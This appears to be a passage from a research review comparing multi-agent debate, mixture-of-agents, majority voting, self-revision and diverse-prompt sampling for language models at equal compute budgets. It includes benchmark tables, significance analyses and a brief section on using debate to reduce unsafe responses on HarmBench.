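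In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that an aggregator that wrote a new response did much better than the same model choosing one of the proposed responses, so the gain did not come only from picking the best answer. They also varied how many answers the aggregator read, all from one model. Its win rate against a GPT-4 model was 47.8% with one answer and 56.7% with six. But these figures come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges which of two responses to an everyday request is better. GPT-4 may prefer a response that merges six others because it covers more ground, so a higher win rate may not mean the aggregator is better at answering hard questions correctly.

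The Göttingen test did have right answers, and one of its smallest configurations performed surprisingly well. With three proposers and one aggregator, four responses in all, it scored 70.1%, higher than a vote over ten samples and with less than half the compute.

Wunderlich and colleagues also replaced some of the copies of the 70B model with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, keeping five proposers and four layers:

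| Proposers | Aggregator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | 70B | 71.4% |
| 70B | 8B | 69.6% |
| 8B | 70B | 52.9% |
| 8B | 8B | 51.2% |

The small model scored 69.6% when it read the large model's answers, although no method got it above 53% on its own. The large model scored 52.9% when it read the small model's answers, more than 11 points below its score without help. If aggregators mainly found and fixed errors, the large model should have overruled many of the bad answers it read, so these results look more like copying. They also conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding on AlpacaEval that models improved even when the answers they read were worse than their own. The difference may lie in the tasks, because a wrong choice among ten options offers less to build on than a weak essay, which can still contain a useful idea.

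### More instances, few rounds, and harder questions

In the Göttingen debates, accuracy rose with the number of instances up to four and fell beyond that. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two instances and made no noticeable difference with more. The experimenters repeated the test with the 8B model, and with the 70B model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. More rounds helped in some of those configurations, but the best debate always had two rounds.

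This differs from Du and colleagues' arithmetic results, where accuracy kept rising until round 4. It matches *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which also found that nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, although in that paper nine votes did as well as the debate. One possible reason later rounds add little is that the transcript gets longer each time. Mixture-of-agents, whose prompts don't accumulate, did benefit from extra layers, and worked best with one more proposer than layers.

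To see which questions gained most, Wunderlich and colleagues had the model answer every question 20 times. They called a question easy if more than 75% of those answers were right, hard if fewer than 25% were, and medium otherwise.

| Budget | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5 times as much | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 times as much | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

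Accuracy rose nine points on the hard questions, 8.5 on the medium ones and 2.2 on the easy ones, and more than half of each gain came at the lowest budgets. The table averages over all the methods, so it does not show that debate in particular suits hard questions. Voting can also raise accuracy on hard questions if the wrong answers are scattered over many options. Even after the gain, the model got more than four out of five hard questions wrong.

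### Whether 1.3 points is more than noise

Debate scored 70.0% and voting 68.7%, a difference of 13 questions in 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at roughly 67% to 73% for debate and 66% to 72% for voting.

Overlapping intervals are not decisive here, because both methods answered the same questions. The significance of the lead depends on how many questions only one method got right. A lead of 13 passes the usual 5% significance test only if there were fewer than about 44 such questions, for example 28 that only debate got right and 15 that only the vote got right. If there were 101, split 57 to 44, a lead at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. Wunderlich and colleagues do not report the split, but more than 44 such questions seems likely, given how often a model's answers to the medium questions vary. In a different comparison,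 *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

Part of debate's lead may also come from having tried more configurations. Its 70.0% is the best of about a dozen, while the vote's 68.7% is the best of about four. If all the configurations were equally good and chance moved each score independently by about a point, the best of twelve would come out about 1.6 points above the average and the best of four about 1.0 above it. That 0.6-point difference would account for nearly half of the 1.3-point lead.

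Wunderlich and colleagues accept that individual intervals overlap, and base their case on the pattern across similar configurations, the other benchmark and the smaller model. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks. Similar configurations answered the same 1,000 questions, so a sample that happened to suit debate would favour all of them. On BIG-Bench Hard, all the methods scored between about 83% and 87%, so it is hard to tell them apart.

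So debate may well have a small advantage over voting at this budget, but the experiment can't rule out that it has none. The evidence for mixture-of-agents is stronger. It answered 27 more questions correctly than voting did, a lead that would be statistically significant even if there were as many as 189 questions that only one of the two methods got right. However, like the debate result, this one comes from the best of many configurations.

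### Merging solutions repeatedly

A newer method extends this idea and produces larger gains. Venkatraman and colleagues keep a pool of 16 solutions to each problem. At each step, the model reads four solutions drawn at random from the pool and writes an improved one, repeating this 16 times to replace the whole pool. The method finally returns one solution at random, so voting doesn't contribute to the score.

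After ten steps, this method raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, from 37.78% to 59.31% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. A rise of more than 21 points is well beyond sampling noise. But the lower score is for the model without any merging, and ten steps with a pool of 16 take at least 160 responses per problem, so the comparison is weak evidence of a gain at an equal token budget. Venkatraman and colleagues also report that the method beat purely parallel and purely sequential alternatives with a small Qwen model on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge.

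*SPIRAL* (2026) compared repeated merging with majority voting at equal numbers of parallel samples and found that merging improved more as that number grew. The two methods did not use equal numbers of tokens, however, because merging generates a new set of solutions at every step, while voting generates only one set. The largest gains came with a model specially trained to merge solutions, so they may not carry over to models without that training.

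### Ten calls each on product listings

*MADIAVE* compared debate with voting at an equal number of model calls. The task was to infer an unstated attribute of a product, such as the shape of a pendant, from its photo and title, across 1,610 listings. GPT-4o was right 85.68% of the time with a single answer, 86.69% with a vote over ten answers, and 87.91% with a five-round debate between two instances, which also takes ten calls.

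The debate figure needs correcting because it matches the result of picking the best round separately for each type of product (round 5 for clothing, round 3 for home goods, and round 2 for footwear, jewellery and food), which requires already knowing the answers. Elsewhere, the paper gives the five-round debate an overall score of 86.83%, and the debate's scores for the separate product types average 87.2%. Its lead over ten votes is therefore between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Repeated runs of a two-round debate typically differed by about 0.4 points.

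A shorter debate provides stronger evidence. Two instances debating for two rounds used only four calls and scored 87.42%, higher than the vote over ten answers. Three runs averaged 87.5%. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because there is only one voting result to compare it with and this was the best of seven debate configurations.

The comparison does not match input tokens. *MADIAVE* argues that matching tokens is hard to enforce and can mislead, because prompts grow at different rates and models reason at different lengths. The problem may be mild in this task, since every call in either a vote or a debate has to process the photo.

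Transcripts of debates between a Llama model and a weaker model called Phi show that reading another model's answer can correct a mistake or introduce one. In one debate, Phi first said a pendant was round. Llama argued that it was taller than wide and that the single measurement in the title must be a length, and Phi correctly changed its answer to oval. In another, Llama correctly identified an ankle boot, while Phi said it was knee-high. After reading each other's reasons, each model switched to the other's answer.

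### Fewer unsafe answers

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, applied debate to safety. In a three-round debate, three different small models respond to a prompt that asks for something harmful. A classifier then labels every response as safe or unsafe. In one extended version, GPT-4o-mini joins in to ask the models probing questions, and a memory supplies written lessons from earlier failures. The table gives the share of unsafe responses to prompts from a test called HarmBench, for two groups of three models:

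| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Debate with questioner and memory | 15.2% | 6.4% |

Asad and colleagues argue that extra compute does not fully explain the benefit of debate. They compared debate with self-critique, in which a model checks its own response against safety rules written by people. Self-critique generated about 35% fewer tokens per turn, so they gave it more revisions until the number of generated tokens nearly matched. Debate still produced fewer unsafe responses. One model, Qwen, needed up to nine self-critique revisions to approach its results from a three-round debate.

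The debaters in that comparison almost certainly had the memory, because without it debate did worse than self-critique on HarmBench. So although both methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, the debaters also had lessons from past failures, an outside questioner, two different models' answers to read and more input tokens. Any of these could explain the result. On CoSafe, which spreads the harmful request over a conversation, debate with the questioner beat self-critique even without the memory, by 4.5% to 8.1% in the first group and 5.8% to 11.2% in the second.

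Debate looks better when compared with independent samples. Each model in the second group answered every HarmBench prompt five times, and 42.7% of the responses were unsafe. For 29.7% of the prompts, all five responses were unsafe, so even a perfect checker could not have picked a safe one. Debate with the questioner but no memory gave unsafe responses to about the same share of prompts, 28.9%, without any checker. This suggests that the exchange produced safe responses to some prompts that a model kept answering unsafely on its own, although the questioner may explain part of the improvement.

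The simplest comparison is between debate and self-revision, both without rules, memory or a questioner. Each model writes the same number of responses in both, and the share of unsafe responses was 4.1 percentage points lower with debate in the first group and 2.3 points lower in the second. The two methods still differ in that debaters read more tokens and read other models' responses. A model that would have complied with a harmful request may refuse simply because another model did.

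## The case that debate is a costlier form of voting

Critics of debate attribute most of its gains to the vote at the end. A debate between three instances starts with three independent answers, and a vote over three answers usually beats a single answer even if no instance reads the others' answers. On this view, the exchange between the first answers and the vote adds little, so a vote over as many independent answers as the debate has responses should score at least as well and use fewer tokens.

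This suggests comparing a debate of three instances over three rounds, which produces nine responses, with a vote over nine fresh samples. If the debate does better, the instances benefited from reading each other's responses. If the two tie, the reading used tokens without improving the result. If the vote does better, the later responses would have been more useful as independent attempts.

### The first comparisons at equal budgets

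Du and colleagues' debate had beaten a vote over three answers by four points on GSM8K. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated that experiment with the same prompts, three instances and GPT-3.5, but used all 1,319 test questions instead of 100. They also ran votes with as many responses as the debate:

| Responses | Vote | Debate |
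|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (two rounds) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (three rounds) |

After the first exchange, the debate scored only 0.7 points higher than a vote over three answers, while adding three more answers to the vote raised its score by 2.8 points. The second exchange added nothing. At nine responses the vote led by 5.2 points, or about 69 questions, which is far too many to be due to chance. The two-point gap at six responses is less certain on its own.

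Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is another way to find the answer a model gives most consistently, with the models tallying the answers themselves instead of relying on an external vote count.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also tested what happens when a model reviews its own work without outside feedback. After two reviews, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Some earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but their software used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K.

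The prompt probably contributed to the sharp drop on CommonsenseQA, because its instruction to find problems with the answer implied that there were some. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost at most three points after two reviews. Still, a model that cannot spot its own errors may not be much better at spotting the errors of an identical copy.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to five models and five tests, and counted input tokens as well as generated ones. Their debates had six instances and up to three rounds. The first round is equivalent to a vote over six answers, so the two methods start level. After that, voting kept improving smoothly, while debate improved more slowly, levelled off or in some cases got worse. Voting generally did better at equal budgets, and its lead was clearer when the budget was measured in tokens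 rather than calls. The exception was HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one article, where voting was only competitive. Each test had 100 questions and the paper gives no error bars, so its small differences are weak evidence.

To explain the plateau, Wang, Jain and colleagues measured the entropy of the six answers in each round. Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when they all differ. With GPT-3.5, it fell from round to round on all five tests, and they suspect that instances were copying each other and settling on wrong answers. Falling entropy alone doesn't show this, because entropy reaches zero whether all six instances settle on the right answer or on the same wrong one. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, since accuracy hardly rose as the instances agreed more.

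A separate measurement gives reason to doubt that models would settle on the right answer. When Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether answers to GSM8K problems were correct, it accepted 99.2% of the right answers but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. It rejected 6% of wrong answers on CommonsenseQA and 46.1% on MATH. GPT-4 had to reply without reasoning first, but reasoning barely improved its judgements in a smaller test.

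Some elaborate methods still outperform voting at equal budgets. In the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player has to make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4 did much better with a tree search that drops unpromising partial solutions than with voting, but GPT-3.5 did better with voting.

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) compared a range of multi-agent debate (MAD) systems with other prompting methods on medical and general questions in *Should we be going MAD?*. As published, the debate systems did not reliably beat voting or similar ways of combining several chains of thought. But several improved once the researchers tuned settings such as how strongly the prompt told the instances to agree with each other. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Are We Going MAD?* (2023), reports that a debate prompt built around this setting beat previously published strategies on medical questions.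 Debate's poor results with its original settings may therefore be partly due to those settings.

### Debate against a single chain of thought

A harsher finding is that debate may not even beat one answer. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a 2025 post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, covers five debate methods and nine benchmarks, and concludes that they fail to beat simpler single-model strategies consistently, even with more computation. A count over four models and nine benchmarks, 36 combinations in all, shows how often each method did better or worse than a single chain of thought:

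| Method | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 13.9% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| AgentVerse | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| ChatEval | 11.1% | 61.1% | 27.8% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 5.6% | 36.1% | 58.3% |
| Multi-Persona | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

None of the five debate methods did better in more than 20% of the combinations, although each used several times as many tokens. Multi-Persona, in which one instance must argue against another, did worst. Du and colleagues' method did best on mathematics, where it was better in a quarter of the combinations and worse in another quarter.

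This is hard to reconcile with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose debates beat a single answer by more than six points. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that plain debate beat single-model baselines on most datasets and with most models, while more adversarial versions often scored below them. The low scores of the adversarial methods therefore seem fairly reliable. The evidence that plain debate loses to a single answer is mixed, and the comparison with voting matters more.

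### Nine responses against nine votes

A much larger comparison came in September 2026 with *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. The researchers ran 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, from eleven developers. Three instances debated for three rounds, and the rival was a majority vote over nine independent samples from the same model. The lone instance in the first column received no other answers, only a request to double-check its own. All the models answered the same 100 questions per test, and the figures are averages over the 23 models:

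| Test | One instance | Nine votes | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |

Debate beat a single instance by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tests with room for improvement, but voting also beat it. On GSM8K and MMLU, the difference between debate and nine votes was well within what chance could produce. On CommonsenseQA, voting scored 2.3 points higher than debate and did better with 16 of the models, while debate did better with three. The two methods generated nearly equal numbers of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

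The averages hide some large differences between models. Debate's small lead on arithmetic comes from one model, Phi-4-mini, which scored 96% in debate and 67% with nine votes. Without it, the vote would be slightly ahead. On GSM8K, nine votes did better than debate with 14 models and worse with five, but the averages are level because debate won by 15 points with Mistral 7B and by four to seven points with three Qwen models.

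The researchers also had the models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked the claims against reference articles. Of the claims they could check, 55.6% were correct after a debate and 64.6% were correct in nine independent biographies. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because no vote is possible between biographies, so the scorers pooled the claims from all nine, compared with three after a debate. Pooling evens out bad drafts but doesn't produce a single better biography.

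The exchange corrected more mistakes than it introduced, with instances changing a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. But using the same number of responses as independent samples improved accuracy at least as much. In ten teams of different models, average accuracy over the four tests rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% up to round 5. On CommonsenseQA, it peaked at 81.0% in round 2 and fell to 78.6% by round 5. Each round added three responses, so even the gain in round 2 does not show that reading other models' answers helps more than adding three votes.

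### Making the instances differ

A supporter of debate might reply that identical copies of a model gain little from debating each other. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested three ways of making the debaters differ: using different models, varying one model's prompt, and varying its temperature. Debate between different models did slightly worse than a vote among those same models.

For the prompts, the researchers wrote 50 eccentric personas, such as a Zen master who answers in riddles and a Soviet-era bureaucrat who insists on forms in triplicate. For each model, they picked the three personas whose descriptions were furthest apart in the model's internal representation. These teams scored below plain debate on every test (last column of the table), with a gap of 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA.

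Personas may lower accuracy because they are too different to understand each other, or because any persona distracts a small model. The researchers tested eleven teams for each model, ranging from three near-identical personas to the three most varied. The near-identical teams did worst, though they should have done best if variety were the problem. They scored below plain debate by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. As the personas became more varied, accuracy stayed flat or rose a little. So the loss came from having a persona, not from the differences between personas. It was smaller for more accurate models and had little to do with the length of the persona descriptions, which were only 11 to 19 words long.

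Du and colleagues had found the opposite, a three-point gain on MMLU when instances played a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Those are ordinary roles that fit the questions, and GPT-3.5 may have been better at playing a role than most of these small models. The gain could also be luck, since they tested on 100 questions.

Varying the temperature across samples made no significant difference in any comparison. Votes over samples drawn at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0 scored within half a point of votes over samples all drawn at 1.0.

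### Two errors that changed the result

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* found in its first analysis that debate scored 1.84 points below voting, averaged over 276 comparisons with three, five or seven instances. Almost all of that deficit was an artefact of the context window, which held 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Five models wrote such long chains of thought that the debate transcript filled the window and left no room for a response. The models returned nothing, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In some seven-instance debates with one Qwen model, more than 93% of the final responses were empty. Repeating the affected runs with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced the deficit to 0.06 points.

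*Reasoning in Token Economies* ran debates of six GPT-3.5 instances over three rounds on MATH. In the GroupDebate experiments, debates of that size exceeded GPT-3.5's context window even with summaries, so overflow could also explain part of debate's plateau on MATH. Overflow is less likely in Huang and colleagues' debates because three instances solving grade-school problems write much less.

The second error favoured debate. On GPQA, the hardest test, debate at first scored 3.2 points higher than nine votes. But a setting had limited eight reasoning models to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per response instead of 41,000. Independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debaters could finish in later rounds by building on each other's answers. After the limit was corrected, one instance scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and nine votes 54.9%.

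In the corrected GPQA runs, debate typically generated only 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote, because instances that had read other answers wrote shorter responses. A vote with the same number of generated tokens would have had five or six samples instead of nine, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of responses favored the vote on this test. But round 3 prompts grew to over 100,000 tokens, and if generated tokens cost five times as much as prompt tokens, the cost of the prompts would cancel most or all of the saving.

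On MMLU-Pro, nine votes beat debate by 62.8% to 60.8%, but this result should be read with more caution because some individual scores look wrong for both methods. One Qwen model scored 78% alone but 53% in debate, and another scored 72% alone but 61% with nine votes. Both drops would be consistent with responses being cut off before they finished.

### Revision at equal generated tokens

Two sets of nine responses can contain different numbers of tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) therefore compared each method with voting at an equal number of generated tokens. He drew 16 samples for every question and voted over random subsets of them to obtain a curve of accuracy against tokens. A method counted as better than voting only if its accuracy was above the curve at the number of tokens it had generated. He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150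 questions each from GSM8K and MATH.

Besides debate, he tested two well-known forms of self-revision. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, it first judges whether its answer is right, and only if it says no does it write down what went wrong and try again. The smallest model approved its own answer every single time, so Reflexion never did anything and the method amounted to one ordinary chain of thought. Mirzaei added a forced version that always retries. The table shows the difference from an equally expensive vote, in percentage points:

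| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH | −6.3 | −9.0 | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH | −5.1 | −4.2 | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | not run |
| 7B, MATH | −6.3 | −10.1 | not run |

Every figure is negative. The losses at 7B for the two forms of self-revision are statistically significant after correcting for testing several methods at once. The debates (three instances, three rounds) used as many tokens as eight or nine votes, and none of their four losses is significant after that correction. With 150 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. The results suggest that debate loses less than self-revision does, and debate could still tie with voting.

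A further experiment shows where the losses may come from. The model wrote eight solutions and then chose the one it judged best, and Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight. Both methods used the same tokens, apart from the short final choice. The most common answer beat the model's choice by 5 to 17 points with the two smaller models and by 1 to 2 points with the 7B model, where the difference could be chance. At every model size, when the two answers disagreed and one was right, it was usually the most common answer.

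This conflicts with the argument that models judge solutions more reliably than they produce them, at least for untrained judges this small. Debate may lose less because it picks its final answer by counting votes.

The comparison ignores input tokens, which favours debate and self-revision. Its limit of 1,024 tokens per response hurts methods that depend on one final answer, since up to 16% of those answers on MATH were cut off, while voting can still work if a few samples are lost. Mathematics also doesn't suit Self-Refine, which was proposed largely for open-ended writing, where a draft can improve in many small ways.

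### One long chain instead

The tokens could also go to a single chain of thought. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave each method the same cap on thinking tokens, which are the tokens of intermediate reasoning without the prompt and the final answer. One chain could use the whole cap. In the debate, two instances shared it: they answered, criticised each other, and left the final answer to an aggregator. In a third method, several instances answered independently and a judge model picked one answer. The questions required combining several facts. These are the averages over four models (two open ones and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5) and two tests:

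| Cap on thinking tokens | One chain | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single chain scored up to three points higher, though the gap was under a point from 5,000. The budget was an upper limit, and the single chain generally used fewer thinking tokens than the other methods, so it was more efficient than the table shows.

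At every token cap, debate did at least as well as independent answers with a judge, which does not fit the idea that debate is just voting with more tokens. But a judge rather than a vote decided among the independent answers, and in Mirzaei's experiment, letting a model choose was often much worse than counting votes. Splitting a small cap among many instances also leaves each one few tokens for reasoning.

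With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, debate beat the single chain by three to five points on the harder test at every cap from 500 tokens up. Gemini tended to stop thinking long before it reached the cap, so a method that called it several times produced more thinking in total. The gap narrowed when Tran and Kiela prompted the single chain to work through possible interpretations of the question first.

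They also offer a theoretical argument for a single chain. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single model has in its context, and M the messages that several instances pass on. The instances write M on the basis of C, so M cannot contain any information about Y that is not already in C:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible guess based on C is therefore at least as good as the best possible guess based on M, since anyone who has C could write the messages and then guess from those.

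The proof is sound, but it assumes a model that makes perfect use of its context, and real models fall well short of that. The question in a mathematics problem determines the answer, so in this sense no message or chain of thought adds information. But the model still has to compute the answer, just as someone has to work out that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 even though the number determines its factors. We can't infer from the inequality whether one long attempt or several short ones are more likely to succeed. In an ordinary debate, every instance also receives the full question, not just the messages.

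Tran and Kiela acknowledge the assumption and tested what happens when it fails. They damaged the context of a Qwen model in different ways and compared one chain with a pipeline that works through a question in separate steps. The single chain did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, and the pipeline did better when they replaced 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single chain stayed ahead throughout. They did not run this experiment with debate, so it is only indirect evidence that debate would help with a corrupted or confusing context.

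### What defenders reply

One reply is that the critics tested weak models, and a better model may be better at recognising a good argument. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Mirzaei stopped at 7 billion parameters, and most of the models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* had fewer than 35 billion. The results for Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in that paper, hint that stronger models gain more from debate. Its debates with varied personas beat nine votes by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA, but each test had only 100 questions. In the Göttingen experiment, debate led ten votes by 1.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is also inconclusive. None of these comparisons used a model close to today's frontier, so it is still unclear whether debate beats voting for the strongest models.

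Defenders can also object that the tests were too easy. Most of the 23 models scored 100% on arithmetic and over 90% on GSM8K, which leaves few mistakes for a debate to correct. This is a fair criticism of those two tests, but it doesn't explain the ties on MMLU and GPQA. On GPQA, even nine votes got almost half the questions wrong. Stronger models would make hardly any mistakes on the easy tests, so a good test of debate with a frontier model needs questions that the model often gets wrong.

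The best-supported objection is that researchers have tested a poor version of debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most used the same design, in which every instance reads every other instance's full response and a vote decides at the end. Researchers had adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (ICML 2026) attributes debate's failures to the incentives in the usual designs. Some prompts tell the instances to defend opposing positions and others tell them to seek consensus. The paper argues that both lead to "debate hacking", in which an instance wins an argument or reaches agreement without getting closer to the right answer.

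Smit and colleagues' results with tuning support this objection. But a fair comparison would tune both sides, since prompt wording and temperature affect voting too. Tuning also requires questions with known answers, and the best settings for one set of questions may not be the best for another. For this reason, Mirzaei fixed every method's settings in advance, and acknowledges that some methods may have performed below their best as a result.

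The critics' case also depends on comparing debate with a vote, and essays, plans and summaries cannot be put to a vote in this way. As Mirzaei points out, the alternative to revision on such tasks is something weaker, such as picking one draft at random, which revision may well beat.

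## The case for spending the budget on diverse samples

The critics of debate would spend its tokens on more samples from the same prompt. Other researchers think this also wastes tokens, because a model that answers one prompt many times keeps returning to the same few approaches. They propose diversity-based sampling, in which the model answers deliberately different prompts and generates each answer without seeing the others. Wang, Jain and colleagues saw answers grow more alike over the rounds of a debate but found no such loss of variety among independent samples.

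The repetition comes partly from training. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) explains that many methods used after a model's initial training make a single answer more likely to be right but narrow the range of solutions the model produces. As a result, extra samples soon stop helping.

### Coverage

Supporters of diverse sampling mostly measure success by coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

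Suppose prompt A solves question 1 with probability 0.4 and never solves question 2, while prompt B does the reverse. A single sample from either prompt is right 20% of the time on average. Eight samples from prompt A solve question 1 at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁸ = 98.3% but never solve question 2, so they cover 49.2% of the two questions on average, and drawing more samples from A can't raise coverage above 50%. Four samples from each prompt solve each question at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87.0%, so average coverage is also 87.0%.

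*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports gains from diverse sampling on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. A program can follow one line of calculation to its end (depth-first search) or extend many lines together (breadth-first search). Dividing the samples evenly between models specialised in each strategy raised coverage at 1,024 samples by up to 8 points. On puzzles chosen to be hard for one of the strategies, the gain was up to 20 points. Single-sample accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly.

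In principle, coordinating samples can help even on a single question. If each of eight samples succeeds with probability 0.1, independent samples include a correct one 57% of the time. If no two samples ever succeeded together, they would include a correct one 80% of the time. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) give this as the ideal case in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, and real prompts will fall well short of it.

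### Ways to make samples differ

The most systematic study of these methods is by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. They varied prompts in four ways:

- Roles: the prompt tells the model to be, for example, an innovator, a perfectionist or a mentor.
- Strategy instructions: the prompt asks for a particular way of working, such as writing the tests before the code or optimising for speed.
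- Injected ideas: a model first writes several ideas for solving the question, and each sample's prompt includes one of them.
- Rephrased questions: a model restates the question in other words, or translates it into Chinese and back.

Roles and strategy instructions come from a fixed list that works for every question of a given type. Ideas and rephrasings are specific to one question and can come from the answering model, a second model or a pool of several. For a programming task about separating groups of parentheses, one idea was to go through the text character by character and keep count of the open parentheses.

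Wu and colleagues use a similar method. One call writes four solution outlines, and four more calls each write a full solution from one outline. For a problem about a game with tokens, the outlines suggested looking for a pattern in small cases, dynamic programming (building up the answer from smaller versions of the problem), graph theory and modular arithmetic. Two of the four solutions reached the right answer, 809, but one of those had ignored its outline. Overall, another model judged that the solutions followed their outlines about 70% of the time. Models trained for long reasoning wrote poor outlines because they tended to start solving the problem immediately, so Wu and colleagues used base models, which have not had that later training, to write the outlines.

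### What the ideas cost

Roles and strategy instructions need no extra calls and add only a sentence or two of input. Giving each of N samples its own idea takes N/m extra calls, rounded up, if each call writes m ideas. For 100 samples, that means 100 extra calls at one idea per call, ten at ten ideas per call, or one if a single call writes the whole list.

The number of calls is a poor measure of token use, because the model has to write every idea and then read it again. In the earlier example, with a 150-token question and 300-token responses, nine plain samples require 2,700 generated tokens and 1,350 read tokens. If one call first writes nine ideas of 100 tokens each, these totals rise to 3,600 and 2,400. At the same five-to-one price ratio, the varied samples cost 1.37 times as much as the plain ones. The last-round debate in that example costs almost the same (1.36 times), although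 it uses more tokens in total (9,450 against 6,000). The nine varied samples therefore have to beat 12 plain ones to justify their price.

The overhead is relatively smaller when the solutions are long. Wu and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens per solution, and a short outline adds very few tokens by comparison. The overhead matters more for small programming tasks, where the solution may be no longer than the idea. The prompt that Wang and colleagues show for such tasks requires at least five full sentences per idea.

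### Variety and fidelity

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem about when mixed prompts leave fewer questions unsolved than the usual prompt. It has two conditions:

- Variation: on any question that at least one prompt can solve, changing the prompt must change the chance of failure by some minimum amount on average.
- Fidelity: each alternative prompt, if it were used for all the samples, must leave at most slightly more questions unsolved than the usual prompt does.

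On question 1 in the example above, a sample fails with probability 0.6 under prompt A and always fails under prompt B. Two samples from a single prompt chosen at random both fail 68% of the time on average, the mean of 0.6² and 1. With one sample from each prompt, both fail only 60% of the time. Mixing prompts is therefore at least as good as using one chosen at random, and fidelity ensures that using any one of them is nearly as good as using the usual prompt.

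The theorem also puts a number on the improvement. Let F(N) be the share of questions still unsolved after N samples, and L the share that would remain unsolved after unlimited samples:

F_mixed(N) ≤ [F_usual(N) − L_usual] / (1 + C_N) + L_mixed

C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε), where μ measures how much the chance of failure varies between prompts and ε is the permitted loss of fidelity.

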